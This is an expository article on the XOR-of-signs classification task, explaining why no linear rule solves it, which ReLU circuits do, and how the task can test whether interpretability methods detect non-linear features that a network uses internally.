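# The XOR-of-signs task as a test of whether a neural network computes a non-linear feature internally

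## The task, and why no linear rule can solve it

The XOR-of-signs task is a small classification problem in which the input is a list of numbers and the label depends only on the first two. The label is +1 if they have the same sign and −1 if their signs differ. The task is named after exclusive-or (XOR), the logical function that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. No linear rule, which compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, gets every case right. A neural network that does get every case right must therefore compute something non-linear between input and output, which makes the task a convenient test for the methods researchers use to look inside networks.

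Those methods belong to interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. They are hard to test on real models because nobody knows the right answer. If a tool indicates that one layer of a language model represents whether a sentence is true, and no one can check this by other means, no one can tell whether the result is a discovery or an artefact. A network that solves XOR must contain a non-linear step, so a tool that misses that step has failed. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, complain that current explanation techniques satisfy intuition more than they provide guarantees. They develop their own exact method on XOR because it is a minimal problem that linear models cannot solve and because a function of two variables can be plotted.

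A network that solves the task must contain some non-linear step, but its success doesn't show which one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests only two candidate algorithms against an XOR network small enough for an exhaustive search of its circuits, and finds 159 perfect minimal mappings from those algorithms to the network's activations.

### Neurons, layers and linear separators

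A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. In many modern networks that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Older work uses a step function or the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) defines hidden units as neurons whose outputs serve only as input to other neurons. A row of hidden units is a hidden layer, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A feature is a property of the input that varies from case to case, such as "x₁ is positive". An intermediate feature is one that the network computes between input and output, where later layers can use it.

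Without the fixed function, extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. What remains is a linear separator, a rule of the form

answer +1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > θ, and −1 otherwise.

With two inputs its boundary is a straight line; with more it is a plane or the higher-dimensional equivalent.

### The task and its variants

Let the input be x = (x₁, …, x_d). The label is

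y = sign(x₁) · sign(x₂).

The remaining coordinates x₃, …, x_d are nuisance coordinates that do not affect the label. The literature contains a family of these tasks, under names such as XOR data, quadrant XOR, XOR clusters and two-bit parity, which differ in how the inputs are generated. There is no single benchmark called "XOR of signs".

- **Four corners.** Both x₁ and x₂ are −1 or +1, and y = x₁x₂. Written with 0 and 1 this is the textbook XOR, except that the textbook gives the label 1 to disagreement. Swapping the two label names changes nothing in what follows.
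- **Uniform square.** The inputs fill [−1, 1]² evenly and each quadrant gets one label, with opposite quadrants sharing it; *NEWRON* (2021) trains on quadrants of this kind. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, use the square [0, 1]² with thresholds at 0.5, as a benchmark for networks that first predict human-readable concepts and then the label. Nuisance coordinates appear in *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), where ten inputs go in and only two matter, so that the experimenters can check whether an explanation tool picks out the right pair.
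- **Gaussian inputs.** Sándor, Pável and Csató (2020), in *Pruning CNN's with linear filter ensembles*, draw x from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, choose two random perpendicular unit vectors a and b, and set y = sign((a·x)(b·x)). This is the same task after a rotation, so the two relevant directions no longer coincide with input coordinates.
- **Noisy clusters.** Here x = ±μ₁ + noise when y = +1 and x = ±μ₂ + noise when y = −1, with μ₁ and μ₂ perpendicular. If μ₁ = (1, 1) and μ₂ = (1, −1), the cluster centres are the four corners again. The version in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) has 40,000 dimensions, of which two carry the signal.
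- **k-way parity.** The label is the sign of the product x₁x₂…x_k. Guo and Barbu (2020), in *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks*, draw the inputs uniformly from [−1, 1]^p and work with k from 3 to 5, since they find k = 2 very simple.

The variants can give the same point different labels. Schlüter and colleagues fix the label only at the corners of [0, 1]² and suggest that a human would choose the rule that outputs 1 when |x₁ − x₂| ≥ 0.5. That rule agrees with the quadrant version at the corners but disagrees with it on a quarter of the square. For example, the point (0.4, 0.6) lies in a "differ" quadrant, but its coordinates are only 0.2 apart, so the rule outputs 0.

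Other researchers deliberately add a shortcut to the nuisance coordinates. In *SynIB* (2026), the input has two halves. Neither is informative by itself, except that one contains a shortcut that correlates with the label during training but not at test time. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) puts a spurious feature in the third coordinate. A linear rule can exploit such a shortcut, so a good training score is no longer evidence that the network computes the XOR.

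### Four inequalities

Suppose a linear separator did solve the four-corner task, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. It would have to satisfy one condition for each corner:

- at (+1, +1): w₁ + w₂ > θ
- at (−1, −1): −w₁ − w₂ > θ
- at (+1, −1): w₁ − w₂ ≤ θ
- at (−1, +1): −w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the first two gives 0 > 2θ, so θ is negative. Adding the last two gives 0 ≤ 2θ, so θ is not negative. This is a contradiction, so no such weights exist. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, give the same four conditions for inputs of 0 and 1. Bland lists all sixteen functions of two yes-or-no inputs, and a linear separator can compute all of them except XOR and its complement.

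A geometric argument gives the same result and also covers the other variants. The two corners where the signs agree have their midpoint at the origin, as do the two where the signs differ. The average of a weighted sum over two points equals its value at their midpoint, so both pairs have the same average score. That average can't be above the threshold for one pair and at or below it for the other, as a linear rule would require. The same argument applies to inputs drawn from the square or a Gaussian, using four points placed symmetrically around the origin, one in each quadrant. Adding nuisance coordinates doesn't change the result, because they can be held fixed while x₁ and x₂ take the four sign patterns.

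That last argument applies to the task as a whole, but not necessarily to a finite training set. When there are fewer training points than dimensions, and the points lie in general position, some linear separator fits any labelling of them. With 40,000 noisy coordinates and a modest sample, a rule that doesn't compute the XOR can therefore score perfectly on the XOR clusters it was trained on, so only accuracy on fresh data is evidence that a rule has learned the XOR.

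### Why neither coordinate helps alone

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative. If x₁ is 0.8, for example, the label is +1 exactly when x₂ is positive, which happens half the time. The same reasoning gives P(y = +1 | x₁) = ½ for every value of x₁, and likewise for x₂. Each input also has zero correlation with the label, since the average of x₁y is the average of |x₁| times the average of sign(x₂), which is zero. For k-way parity with symmetric inputs, even k − 1 of the relevant coordinates together give no information about the label. Guo and Barbu chose the task because a method that screens variables one at a time cannot tell a relevant coordinate from a nuisance one.

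The symmetry of the inputs matters because if x₂ were positive 70% of the time, the sign of x₁ alone would predict the label with 70% accuracy, and a tool's output crediting x₁ by itself would be correct.

### The linear baseline is not 50%

A linear separator does no better than chance if its line passes through the origin, though some other lines do better. Replacing x with −x flips both signs, so the label stays the same, but the separator's output reverses. The separator therefore classifies exactly one point in each such pair correctly.

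Shifting the line away from the origin breaks the tie. On the four corners, the rule "answer +1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1" cuts off the corner (+1, +1) and labels everything else −1. It is wrong only at (−1, −1). The linear baseline, meaning the best accuracy that a linear separator reaches from the relevant inputs alone, is thus 75%. Elsewhere it depends on how the inputs spread out:

| Inputs | A best linear rule | Accuracy |
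|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely corners | +1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 75% |
| Uniform on [−1, 1]² | +1 if x₁ + x₂ > 2/3 | 66.7% |
| Isotropic Gaussian | +1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.95 | 62.5% |
| Three-bit parity | +1 if the sum of the bits is below 0 | 75% |
| Four- or five-bit parity | a threshold on the sum of the bits | 68.75% |

On the square, whose area is 4, a linear rule can output +1 above the line x₁ + x₂ = c, with c between 0 and 1, and −1 below it. This rule is wrong on the whole quadrant where both inputs are negative, which has area 1; on the triangle of the positive quadrant below the line, which has area c²/2; and on two triangles above the line in the quadrants where the signs differ, which have a combined area of (1 − c)². The total, 1 + c²/2 + (1 − c)², is smallest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, so the rule is right on two thirds of the square.

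The Gaussian case is easier to analyze after rotating the axes by 45 degrees. Let u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. These are independent standard Gaussians, and x₁x₂ = (u² − v²)/2, so the label is +1 exactly when |u| > |v|. Let m ≈ 0.674 be the median of |v|. |u| is above m half the time. On average, the label is +1 in three quarters of cases when |u| is above m, and −1 in three quarters of cases when it is below. A single line can separate only one tail from the middle, so the best linear rule predicts +1 for u > m and −1 otherwise. Its accuracy is 3/4 on the upper tail (a quarter of the data), 3/4 in the middle (half the data) and 1/4 on the lower tail (the remaining quarter), for a total of 3/16 + 6/16 + 1/16 = 62.5%. In both the square and the Gaussian, tilting the line away from the diagonal lowers the accuracy.

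Ordinary fitting will usually not find a line that gets three of the four corners right. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear separator, gives zero weights on the four balanced corners because neither coordinate correlates with the label, so it outputs a probability of one half everywhere. In a finite sample, chance imbalances among the corners decide where the fitted line falls, and it may get one, two or three of them right. An experimenter who fits such a model to the raw inputs and takes its 50% accuracy as the baseline has measured only what the fitting procedure achieves, and the best line may still score 75%.

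Suppose a tool recovers the XOR label from some layer with 72% accuracy. If the inputs are the four corners, a linear rule on the raw inputs does better, so the layer may contain only a copy of x₁ and x₂. If the inputs are Gaussian, 72% is almost ten points above the best linear rule on the inputs, so some non-linear computation must have taken place.

The same caution applies to the networks themselves. The LessWrong post *investigating basin volume with xor networks* describes a small sigmoid network that stayed at 75% on binary XOR, even after the training settings were tuned. A network with no hidden layer gets the same score. Sándor and colleagues also report failed runs at about 75%, but on Gaussian data, where the score has a different meaning. Those networks give one label to three quarters of the data and the opposite label to the rest. If the remaining quarter is a single quadrant,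 the boundary has a bend, which no linear separator can produce, so the network has computed something non-linear, though not the XOR.

### Perceptrons and hidden units

The task is well known because of an early dispute about what neural networks could do. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed around 1960, came with a learning rule that was certain to find suitable weights if they existed. Minsky and Papert asked which functions have such weights. They defined the order of a function as the smallest k for which the function can be computed by comparing a weighted sum of conditions with a threshold, where each condition depends on at most k inputs. AND and OR have order 1. XOR has order 2, since for inputs of 0 and 1 it is true exactly when x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0, and the product term depends on both inputs.

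Parity over n inputs was their harder case. Since parity ignores the order of the inputs, averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the inputs turns the weighted sum into a polynomial in the number of inputs that are on. Parity flips each time that number increases by one, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times between 0 and n, which requires degree n. At least one condition in the sum must therefore depend on all n inputs. Two-bit XOR is the smallest instance, with n = 2.

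Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) developed the theory at book length. According to a Lehigh University library note, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, XOR was among the book's main complaints, and the critique made neural networks unpopular for a time. Most of the theorems, according to the online guide *reading perceptron book*, concern machines that already have a layer of intermediate conditions, and how large those conditions must become as the input grows. The popular account, in which Minsky and Papert noticed that a perceptron cannot compute XOR, therefore understates the mathematics.

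Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a report that became a book chapter in 1986, credit Minsky and Papert with observing that a suitable hidden layer can support any mapping from input to output. The field lacked a dependable way to train such a layer. Rumelhart and colleagues say XOR is difficult because the input patterns that overlap least, 00 and 11, must produce the same output. A network without hidden units can solve the problem if it is given a third input that is on only when the first two are both on. A hidden unit can supply that third input inside the network.

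Their training method, back-propagation, passes the error at the output backwards through the network to adjust the hidden weights. They ran it on XOR hundreds of times, and it got stuck only twice. One successful run trained a network with a single hidden unit in 558 sweeps through the four patterns. That unit came on when neither input was on, whereas the hidden unit in the solution they had drawn by hand came on when both were.

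## How a hidden layer computes the XOR, and what counts as computing it internally

The trained and hand-drawn networks of Rumelhart and colleagues both computed XOR, but their hidden units responded to different inputs. Using the task to test an interpretability tool requires a feature that the network certainly contains, so the tester has to know how much hidden units can differ between networks that compute XOR. A few circuits are small enough to work through completely.

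### Binary inputs: OR minus AND

With inputs of 0 and 1, the textbook circuit computes XOR by counting how many inputs are 1. One hidden neuron outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 (OR), another outputs 1 when both are (AND), and the circuit subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. That gives 0 − 0 = 0 for (0, 0), 1 − 0 = 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 1 − 1 = 0 for (1, 1). Both neurons compute the same sum, x₁ + x₂, and differ only in their thresholds.

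Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, use this network to illustrate an algebraic way of describing hidden layers. They record each neuron as on or off, so that every input yields a code of four digits: x₁, x₂, the OR neuron x₃ and the AND neuron x₄. The four inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give 0000, 1010, 0110 and 1111. Of the sixteen conceivable codes, only 1010 and 0110 occur when the XOR is true, and four equations single them out:

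1 − x₁ − x₂ = 0, x₁x₂ = 0, 1 − x₃ = 0, x₄ = 0.

The equations mean that exactly one input is on, OR is on and AND is off. Yerrapati and colleagues call this a complete algebraic description of the classification mechanism, which is too strong. The first two equations contain only the inputs, so they hold for these two inputs in any network, trained or not. The other two describe hidden neurons, but the code leaves out the output neuron, so the equations cannot show that the output depends on OR and AND. We know it does in this example because the weights are given.

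Training can produce the same circuit. *XOR*, an online reproduction of the experiment by Rumelhart and colleagues, trains a sigmoid network with two hidden units and describes one as roughly an OR and the other as roughly an AND. The network's outputs for the four patterns are 0.24, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.22, which round to the correct answers.

With ReLU neurons, the counting circuit becomes relu(n) − 2·relu(n − 1), where n = x₁ + x₂. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) gives a different two-neuron solution, relu(x₂ − x₁) + relu(x₁ − x₂), which equals |x₁ − x₂|. The two circuits give the same output on all four inputs, but their hidden layers merge different pairs of inputs. The counting neurons have the same activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the comparing neurons have the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

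Both solutions appear when training starts from random weights. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks on the four corners (±1, ±1). Of these, 296 reached a loss close to zero, and a cluster analysis sorted them into six types. Three types depend on the input only through x₂ − x₁ and three only through x₁ + x₂. Either quantity takes three values on the four corners, with one label at the middle value and the other at both extremes. The two most common types, with 88 and 83 networks, compute the quantity's absolute value and compare it with a threshold. In the other four, with 25 to 34 networks each, the input weights of both neurons point the same way, and the neuron that activates second reverses the trend in the output, as in OR minus AND. Theiss and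 colleagues do not claim that these six types are the only ones.

All these networks classify the corners correctly, but none of them computes whether two signs agree. For example, the type that outputs "differ" when |x₁ − x₂| exceeds 1 is Schlüter and colleagues' rule rescaled to [−1, 1]², and it is also wrong on a quarter of the square. It does worse outside the square, where it outputs "differ" for (5, 1) even though both numbers are positive.

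### Three circuits for real-valued inputs

On the quadrants the boundary has to follow both axes, and the following circuit does so exactly.

Circuit A: f = ½(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)

Four ReLU neurons can compute f = ½|x₁ + x₂| − ½|x₁ − x₂|, because |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z). Their output weights are ½, ½, −½ and −½. If x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, |x₁ + x₂| is the sum of their magnitudes and |x₁ − x₂| is the difference between their magnitudes. If the signs differ, these two values swap. Half the sum minus half the difference is the smaller magnitude, so f equals min(|x₁|, |x₂|) when the signs agree and −min(|x₁|, |x₂|) when they differ. The sign of f is therefore the label, and its absolute value is the distance from the input to the nearer axis.

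Circuit B: g = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁) − relu(x₂)

When both inputs are positive the terms cancel, and when both are negative every neuron is off, so g = 0 in both cases. When the signs differ, g = −min(|x₁|, |x₂|). Up to a constant factor, this is the three-neuron solution that Sándor and colleagues give for their rotated version. One class sits exactly on the threshold, so in practice the output needs a small positive bias. Points with differing signs that lie closer to an axis than that bias then get the wrong label. With a bias of 0.05, this mislabels 4.9% of points drawn uniformly from the square.

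Circuit C: h = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂) − x₂

The last term is a skip connection, a path that carries an input past the hidden layer to the output. Since relu(z) = ½(|z| + z), the two neurons together give f + x₂. Subtracting x₂ leaves f, so C computes the same function as A with half the neurons.

| Input | A: four neurons | f | B: three neurons | g | C: two neurons, skip term | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
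| (2, 1) | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 3, 1, −1 | 1 |
| (−2, −1) | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, +1 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 1, 0, 3, 0 | −1 | 1, 2, 0 | −1 | 1, 3, +1 | −1 |
| (−2, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 3 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, −1 | −1 |

(The neurons of A are relu(x₁ + x₂), relu(−x₁ − x₂), relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁), in that order.)

Without the skip connection, two ReLU neurons cannot label all four quadrants correctly. The decision boundary has four arms that meet at the origin, so each neuron must switch on along a line through the origin, and the two lines cut the plane into four wedges. In one wedge both neurons are off and the output is constant. In each of the two neighbouring wedges only one neuron is on, and its contribution never changes sign. Each of these three wedges must therefore fit inside one quadrant, which is possible only if the lines are the axes. The two neighbouring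 wedges then share a label, so both neurons change the output in the same direction, and the wedge where both are on cannot get the opposite label.

Sándor and colleagues used this known minimum to test a method for shrinking networks. They trained networks with ten hidden neurons, removed seven, retrained the rest and counted a success if accuracy reached 95%. When they chose the neurons by estimated effect on the loss and removed them in stages, 88% of attempts succeeded. Random removal succeeded in 39.8%, about the same as training a three-neuron network from scratch (40.4%). The larger network evidently contains a good starting point for a three-neuron solution. It does not necessarily contain circuit B itself, because retraining can change the surviving neurons' directions, which the experiment did not measure.

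Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, examined the inside of a trained network. They wanted to understand classifiers for collider data in particle physics, and first tried their method on a toy problem. They trained a network with eleven hidden layers on a million pairs (x, y) from the square, labelled by the sign of xy. For a chosen neuron, they started from random inputs, adjusted them step by step until the neuron's activation passed a set level, then plotted the resulting inputs. Two neurons in the second hidden layer seemed to follow x + y and y − x, the same sums that A and C use. By the fifth hidden layer, a neuron more or less solved the problem. Its most confident outputs were in the outer corners of the square, although the training data did not single them out. The function f behaves the same way, because min(|x₁|, |x₂|) is largest in the corners.

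The resemblance is little more than suggestive. Roxlo and Reece judged a few neurons by eye and, in this toy case, didn't intervene on them or compare them with those in an untrained network. Some of the 64 neurons in the second hidden layer would probably lie near a diagonal by chance.

### Some non-linear feature, but which one?

None of the three circuits computes the sign of x₁ and the sign of x₂ and then compares them, as a person programming the task would. B comes closest, since relu(x₁) is above zero exactly when x₁ is positive, but it also needs the magnitudes. If on/off indicators replace relu(x₁) and relu(x₂), the input (2, −1) gives 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, the value for agreement, even though the signs differ.

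A ReLU network can compute the signs first if it has a second hidden layer. The expression relu(Kx + 1) − relu(Kx − 1) − 1 equals +1 for x above 1/K and −1 for x below −1/K, with a steep ramp in between. Two such ramps turn the inputs into near-signs s₁ and s₂, and the second layer compares them by computing |s₁ + s₂| − 1. Away from the axes, this network gives the same labels as circuit A but computes them in different steps.

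With more inputs, there are more ways to compute the XOR. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) gives several exact ReLU networks for the XOR of r bits. One has constant depth and a width that grows with r. Another combines small XOR modules in stages. A third has at most two neurons per layer and depth 2⌈log₂ r⌉, and works by repeatedly folding the count of bits that are on. For four bits, the count ranges from 0 to 4. Folding this range at its middle sends 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, which keeps odd numbers odd and even numbers even. A second fold sends 0, 1, 2 to 0, 1, 0, which is the parity.

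In the staged network, whose modules each take two inputs, the XOR of the first two bits is an intermediate feature. The folding network has no such feature. The inputs 1100 and 1010 both have s = 2, so they produce identical hidden activations, even though the first two bits agree in 1100 and differ in 1010. A search for this partial XOR in the folding network should therefore find nothing.

The basic unit of the network matters too. Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2021), in *Logical Activation Functions*, propose units that take two inputs at once, among them

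sgn(xy) · min(|x|, |y|),

which is circuit A's function packed into a single unit. They reach it from probability. Suppose x and y are the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of two independent events. The log-odds that both happen or neither does is then roughly this expression. For log-odds of 2 and 1 the exact value is about 0.74 and the approximation gives 1. In a test on the parity of four inputs, a small network built from these units learned sparse weights and classified every case correctly, while a ReLU network in the same test reached 60%. So the XOR of two inputs may be one unit in one architecture and a sum over four in another.

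Networks that compute exactly the same function can have different hidden layers. Theiss and colleagues compare hidden layers by a table of similarities between the activations for each pair of inputs, a common method in neuroscience. They then change a network without changing its output by adding a neuron with output weight zero, duplicating a neuron and splitting its output weight between the copies, or doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing one. After such changes, two networks that compute exactly the same function for XOR can have almost uncorrelated similarity tables, and networks that compute different functions can have highly correlated ones. If the sum of squared weights must also be as small as possible, each of their six types has a single similarity table at any width.

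### Three senses of "computes the feature internally"

The claim that a network computes the XOR internally can mean at least three things, and the same circuit can satisfy some of them but not others.

The weakest criterion is that the XOR is linearly readable, meaning that a linear separator applied to some layer's activations classifies it accurately. Any network with one hidden layer and no skip connection meets this criterion if it solves the task, because its output neuron is such a separator. Finding the XOR in that hidden layer therefore only confirms that the network solves the task.

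Circuit C shows how a skip connection changes this. Both hidden neurons are off wherever x₁ is below −|x₂|. This region is a quarter of the plane and contains both labels in equal parts, and only the skip term distinguishes them. No classifier based only on the two hidden neurons, linear or non-linear, can beat chance there. The network computes the XOR exactly, but an experimenter who looked only at its hidden neurons would conclude that it had not fully computed it.

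A feature can also be readable from a layer without being prominent in it. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to report two features of the same input, an easy linear one and a hard, highly non-linear one. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over half of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, even though the output needed both equally. A tool that ranks directions by variance could well miss the hard feature. An earlier study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), counted the variance explained by every pattern of the relevant inputs, in case the network represented the ingredients of the hard feature more strongly than the finished feature. A large gap remained when the network learned both features together, but it vanished when the hard feature had a head start in training.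 The gap therefore seems to come partly from learning order and partly from the many ways there are to represent a hard feature.

A stronger claim is that the feature is causally used, meaning that changing its value inside the network changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Circuit A shows that a feature can be readable without being used. If we change only its output weights, from ½, ½, −½, −½ to ½, −½, ½, −½, the output becomes x₁. For (2, −1), the activations are still 1, 0, 3, 0, but the output is now ½(1 + 3) = 2. The XOR is still perfectly readable from the hidden layer, but nothing in the network uses it.

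Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the idea of use precise. They compare a network L with a simpler algorithm H by means of two translations, τ for states and ω for interventions. H is a faithful account of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the translation covers. In words: intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, and you get what you would have got by making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running that.

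Their worked example computes the negation of XOR as an intermediate variable. The network takes four inputs of 0 or 1 and determines whether "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. The first layer computes relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁), and does the same for the other pair. x₁ equals x₂ when the first two neurons have equal activations, which happens only when both are zero. Later layers depend on whether x₁ equals x₂.

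But whether a feature is used depends on how the algorithm is described. Geiger and colleagues redraw the same algorithm with "x₁ equals x₂" and the final answer as its two internal variables, so that the answer depends directly on all four inputs. Changing "x₁ equals x₂" alone in this version leaves the output unchanged. This is consistent with the original version, where changing that variable while holding the answer fixed means changing both pair variables at once. A claim that a feature is causally used therefore has to specify what the experimenter held constant.

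The strongest claim is that an identifiable component, either a neuron or a definite group of neurons, outputs the XOR. In A, B and C, no hidden neuron does. Thresholding any neuron in the first hidden layer gives a linear rule on the inputs, so no such neuron can beat the linear baseline. The XOR appears only at the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations plus any skip term. In a network made of the two-input units of Lowe and colleagues, a single hidden neuron could output the XOR.

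### Networks that need the XOR and networks that do not

If the XOR is the label, it coincides with the output, so it is hard to say what it would mean for the network to use it. A proper test needs networks that compute the XOR midway, with further computation after it, and also networks in which a tool should find nothing. The design below follows from the circuits and is not a published protocol, though the network of Geiger and colleagues could serve as one half of it.

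Both controls use a third input, x₃. In the positive control, the label is +1 when x₁ and x₂ agree in sign and x₃ is positive. In the negative control, it is +1 when x₁ and x₃ are both positive. Otherwise the label is −1. With symmetric, independent inputs, each label is +1 a quarter of the time. Each network combines the outputs of circuit A's four neurons into a single number m, then outputs min(m, x₃). This takes one more ReLU neuron, since min(m, x₃) = m − relu(m − x₃).

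| | Positive control | Negative control |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the four neurons to m | ½, ½, −½, −½ | ½, −½, ½, −½ |
| Value of m | XOR label × min(\|x₁\|, \|x₂\|) | x₁ |
| XOR readable from the four neurons | perfectly | perfectly |
| XOR readable from m | perfectly | at chance |
| m for (2, −1, 3), and the output | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Output if m comes from (2, 1, 3) instead | 1 | 2 |

The two networks differ in the signs of two weights. Their first layers are identical, so every method that looks only at first-layer activations must give identical results for both, whether it trains a separator, groups similar inputs or measures variance. Such a method may correctly show that the XOR is readable, but it cannot show that the network uses it. To tell the two networks apart, a tool must account for what happens downstream. The simplest way is to replace m, as in the last row.

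The third member of the set is a network of the same shape with random weights. It is included so that effects of the architecture aren't attributed to training, since a random layer of ReLU neurons already transforms the input non-linearly and can make the XOR partly readable. A tool passes only if its result for the positive control differs from its results for the other two. Success on the positive control alone is weak evidence, because a tool that always reports an XOR would also succeed.

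These networks are built by hand because training on the positive control's label does not guarantee that the XOR appears in an intermediate layer. A trained network could use two detectors, one for "all three inputs positive" and one for "x₁ and x₂ negative, x₃ positive", and output +1 when either is on. Its output would always be correct. But when x₃ is negative, both detectors are off whatever the signs of x₁ and x₂, so in half of all cases the detectors give no information about the XOR. A naive reading of the test would count a tool as failing if it found no XOR in this network, even though the tool had described the network correctly.

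A bottleneck rules this out if the inputs are continuous. When only one number computed from x₁ and x₂ can reach the layers that receive x₃, that number has to determine whether the signs of x₁ and x₂ agree, because the output is exactly that when x₃ is positive. On the four corners, where each input is ±1, the number could be x₁ + 2x₂. Its values −3, −1, 1 and 3 identify both signs, so the later layers could compute the XOR. On the square or with Gaussian inputs, no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ is enough, because almost every line on which the sum is constant passes through quadrants with different labels. The non-linear step then has to come before the bottleneck, so the experimenter knows where to look for it.

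## How training finds the feature

In practice, gradient descent sets the weights. It starts from random values and repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the outputs fit the labels. On the XOR-of-signs task, it often finds the directions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ that circuit A uses. But it sometimes fails, and some networks score well without these directions, so anyone testing a tool on trained networks needs to know when training produces the feature.

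### No push from single inputs

Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and small random weights. Each neuron adds a·relu(w·x) to the output, where w·x is its weighted sum of the inputs and a is its output weight. While the output is still close to zero, the neurons hardly affect one another, and gradient descent moves the input weights of each in the direction

a · E[ y · x · 1(w·x > 0) ].

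Here E is the average over the data, and 1(w·x > 0) equals 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

If the neuron were on for every input, this would be a·E[y·x]. Every entry of that average is zero, since no single coordinate of x correlates with the label. A ReLU neuron's weights get a nonzero average update only because the neuron is off for some inputs.

In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) calculates that push for inputs whose d coordinates are each −1 or +1 with equal probability. Her label is −x₁x₂ and the label below is x₁x₂, so the two directions swap roles here.

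Pair each input with the one that has the signs of x₁ and x₂ reversed and the same nuisance coordinates. Both have the same label. If the neuron is on for both, their contributions to the first two weights cancel, and if it is off for both, they contribute nothing. A contribution survives only when the neuron is on for one and off for the other, which requires |w₁x₁ + w₂x₂| to exceed the size of the nuisance part of the weighted sum. With many nuisance coordinates that part is roughly Gaussian, so the probability of this is roughly proportional to |w₁x₁ + w₂x₂| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Averaging over the four sign patterns gives

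push on w₁ = c·w₂ and push on w₂ = c·w₁, with c = a / (‖w‖√(2π)).

Training changes each weight at a rate proportional to the other. If a is positive, this makes w₁ + w₂ exponentially grow and w₁ − w₂ exponentially shrink, and the reverse happens if a is negative.

For example, let a neuron have a = 1, ‖w‖ = 1, w₁ = 0.03 and w₂ = −0.01. It starts closer to x₁ − x₂, since the difference of its weights is 0.04 and their sum is only 0.02. By the time the sum has grown twentyfold to 0.4, the difference has shrunk to 0.002, and both weights are about 0.2. Neurons with positive output weights thus turn towards x₁ + x₂ or its negative, and those with negative output weights turn towards x₁ − x₂ or its negative, which gives the four neurons of circuit A.

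The effect is second-order because the loss falls in proportion to a·w₁·w₂, a product of two small numbers. The loss surface has a saddle at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where it is flat but falls along one diagonal and rises along the other. A random start lies close to the saddle because each weight is typically 1/√d of the length of w. The useful combination has to grow by a factor of about √d to dominate, which takes time proportional to log d.

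The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much data training needs. The initial push on w₁ is of order a/√d. If gradient descent estimates it from m examples, the estimate has a random error of order a/√m, which is larger than the push unless m is at least of order d.

### Learned features and fixed features

A kernel method keeps its features fixed. It scores a new input with a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, and training adjusts only the coefficients in the sum. The neural tangent kernel is the similarity measure that describes a very wide network whose weights barely move during training.

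Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, compare this kernel with a network that can change its features. They rotate the four corners by 45 degrees, so that (±1, 0) has the label +1 and (0, ±1) the label −1, and add d − 2 random bits that don't affect the label. They prove that with up to d² examples, every predictor built from the kernel, whatever its coefficients, misclassifies at least a constant fraction of new inputs. The kernel spreads its weight over infinitely many random features and cannot concentrate it on the few that matter.

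Wei and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared weights to the network's loss. At the minimum of that loss, the error on fresh inputs is at most of order √(d/n) for n training examples, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. This does not show that training reaches the minimum. They prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches it in infinitely wide networks, but they assume a smoothness that ReLU networks lack.

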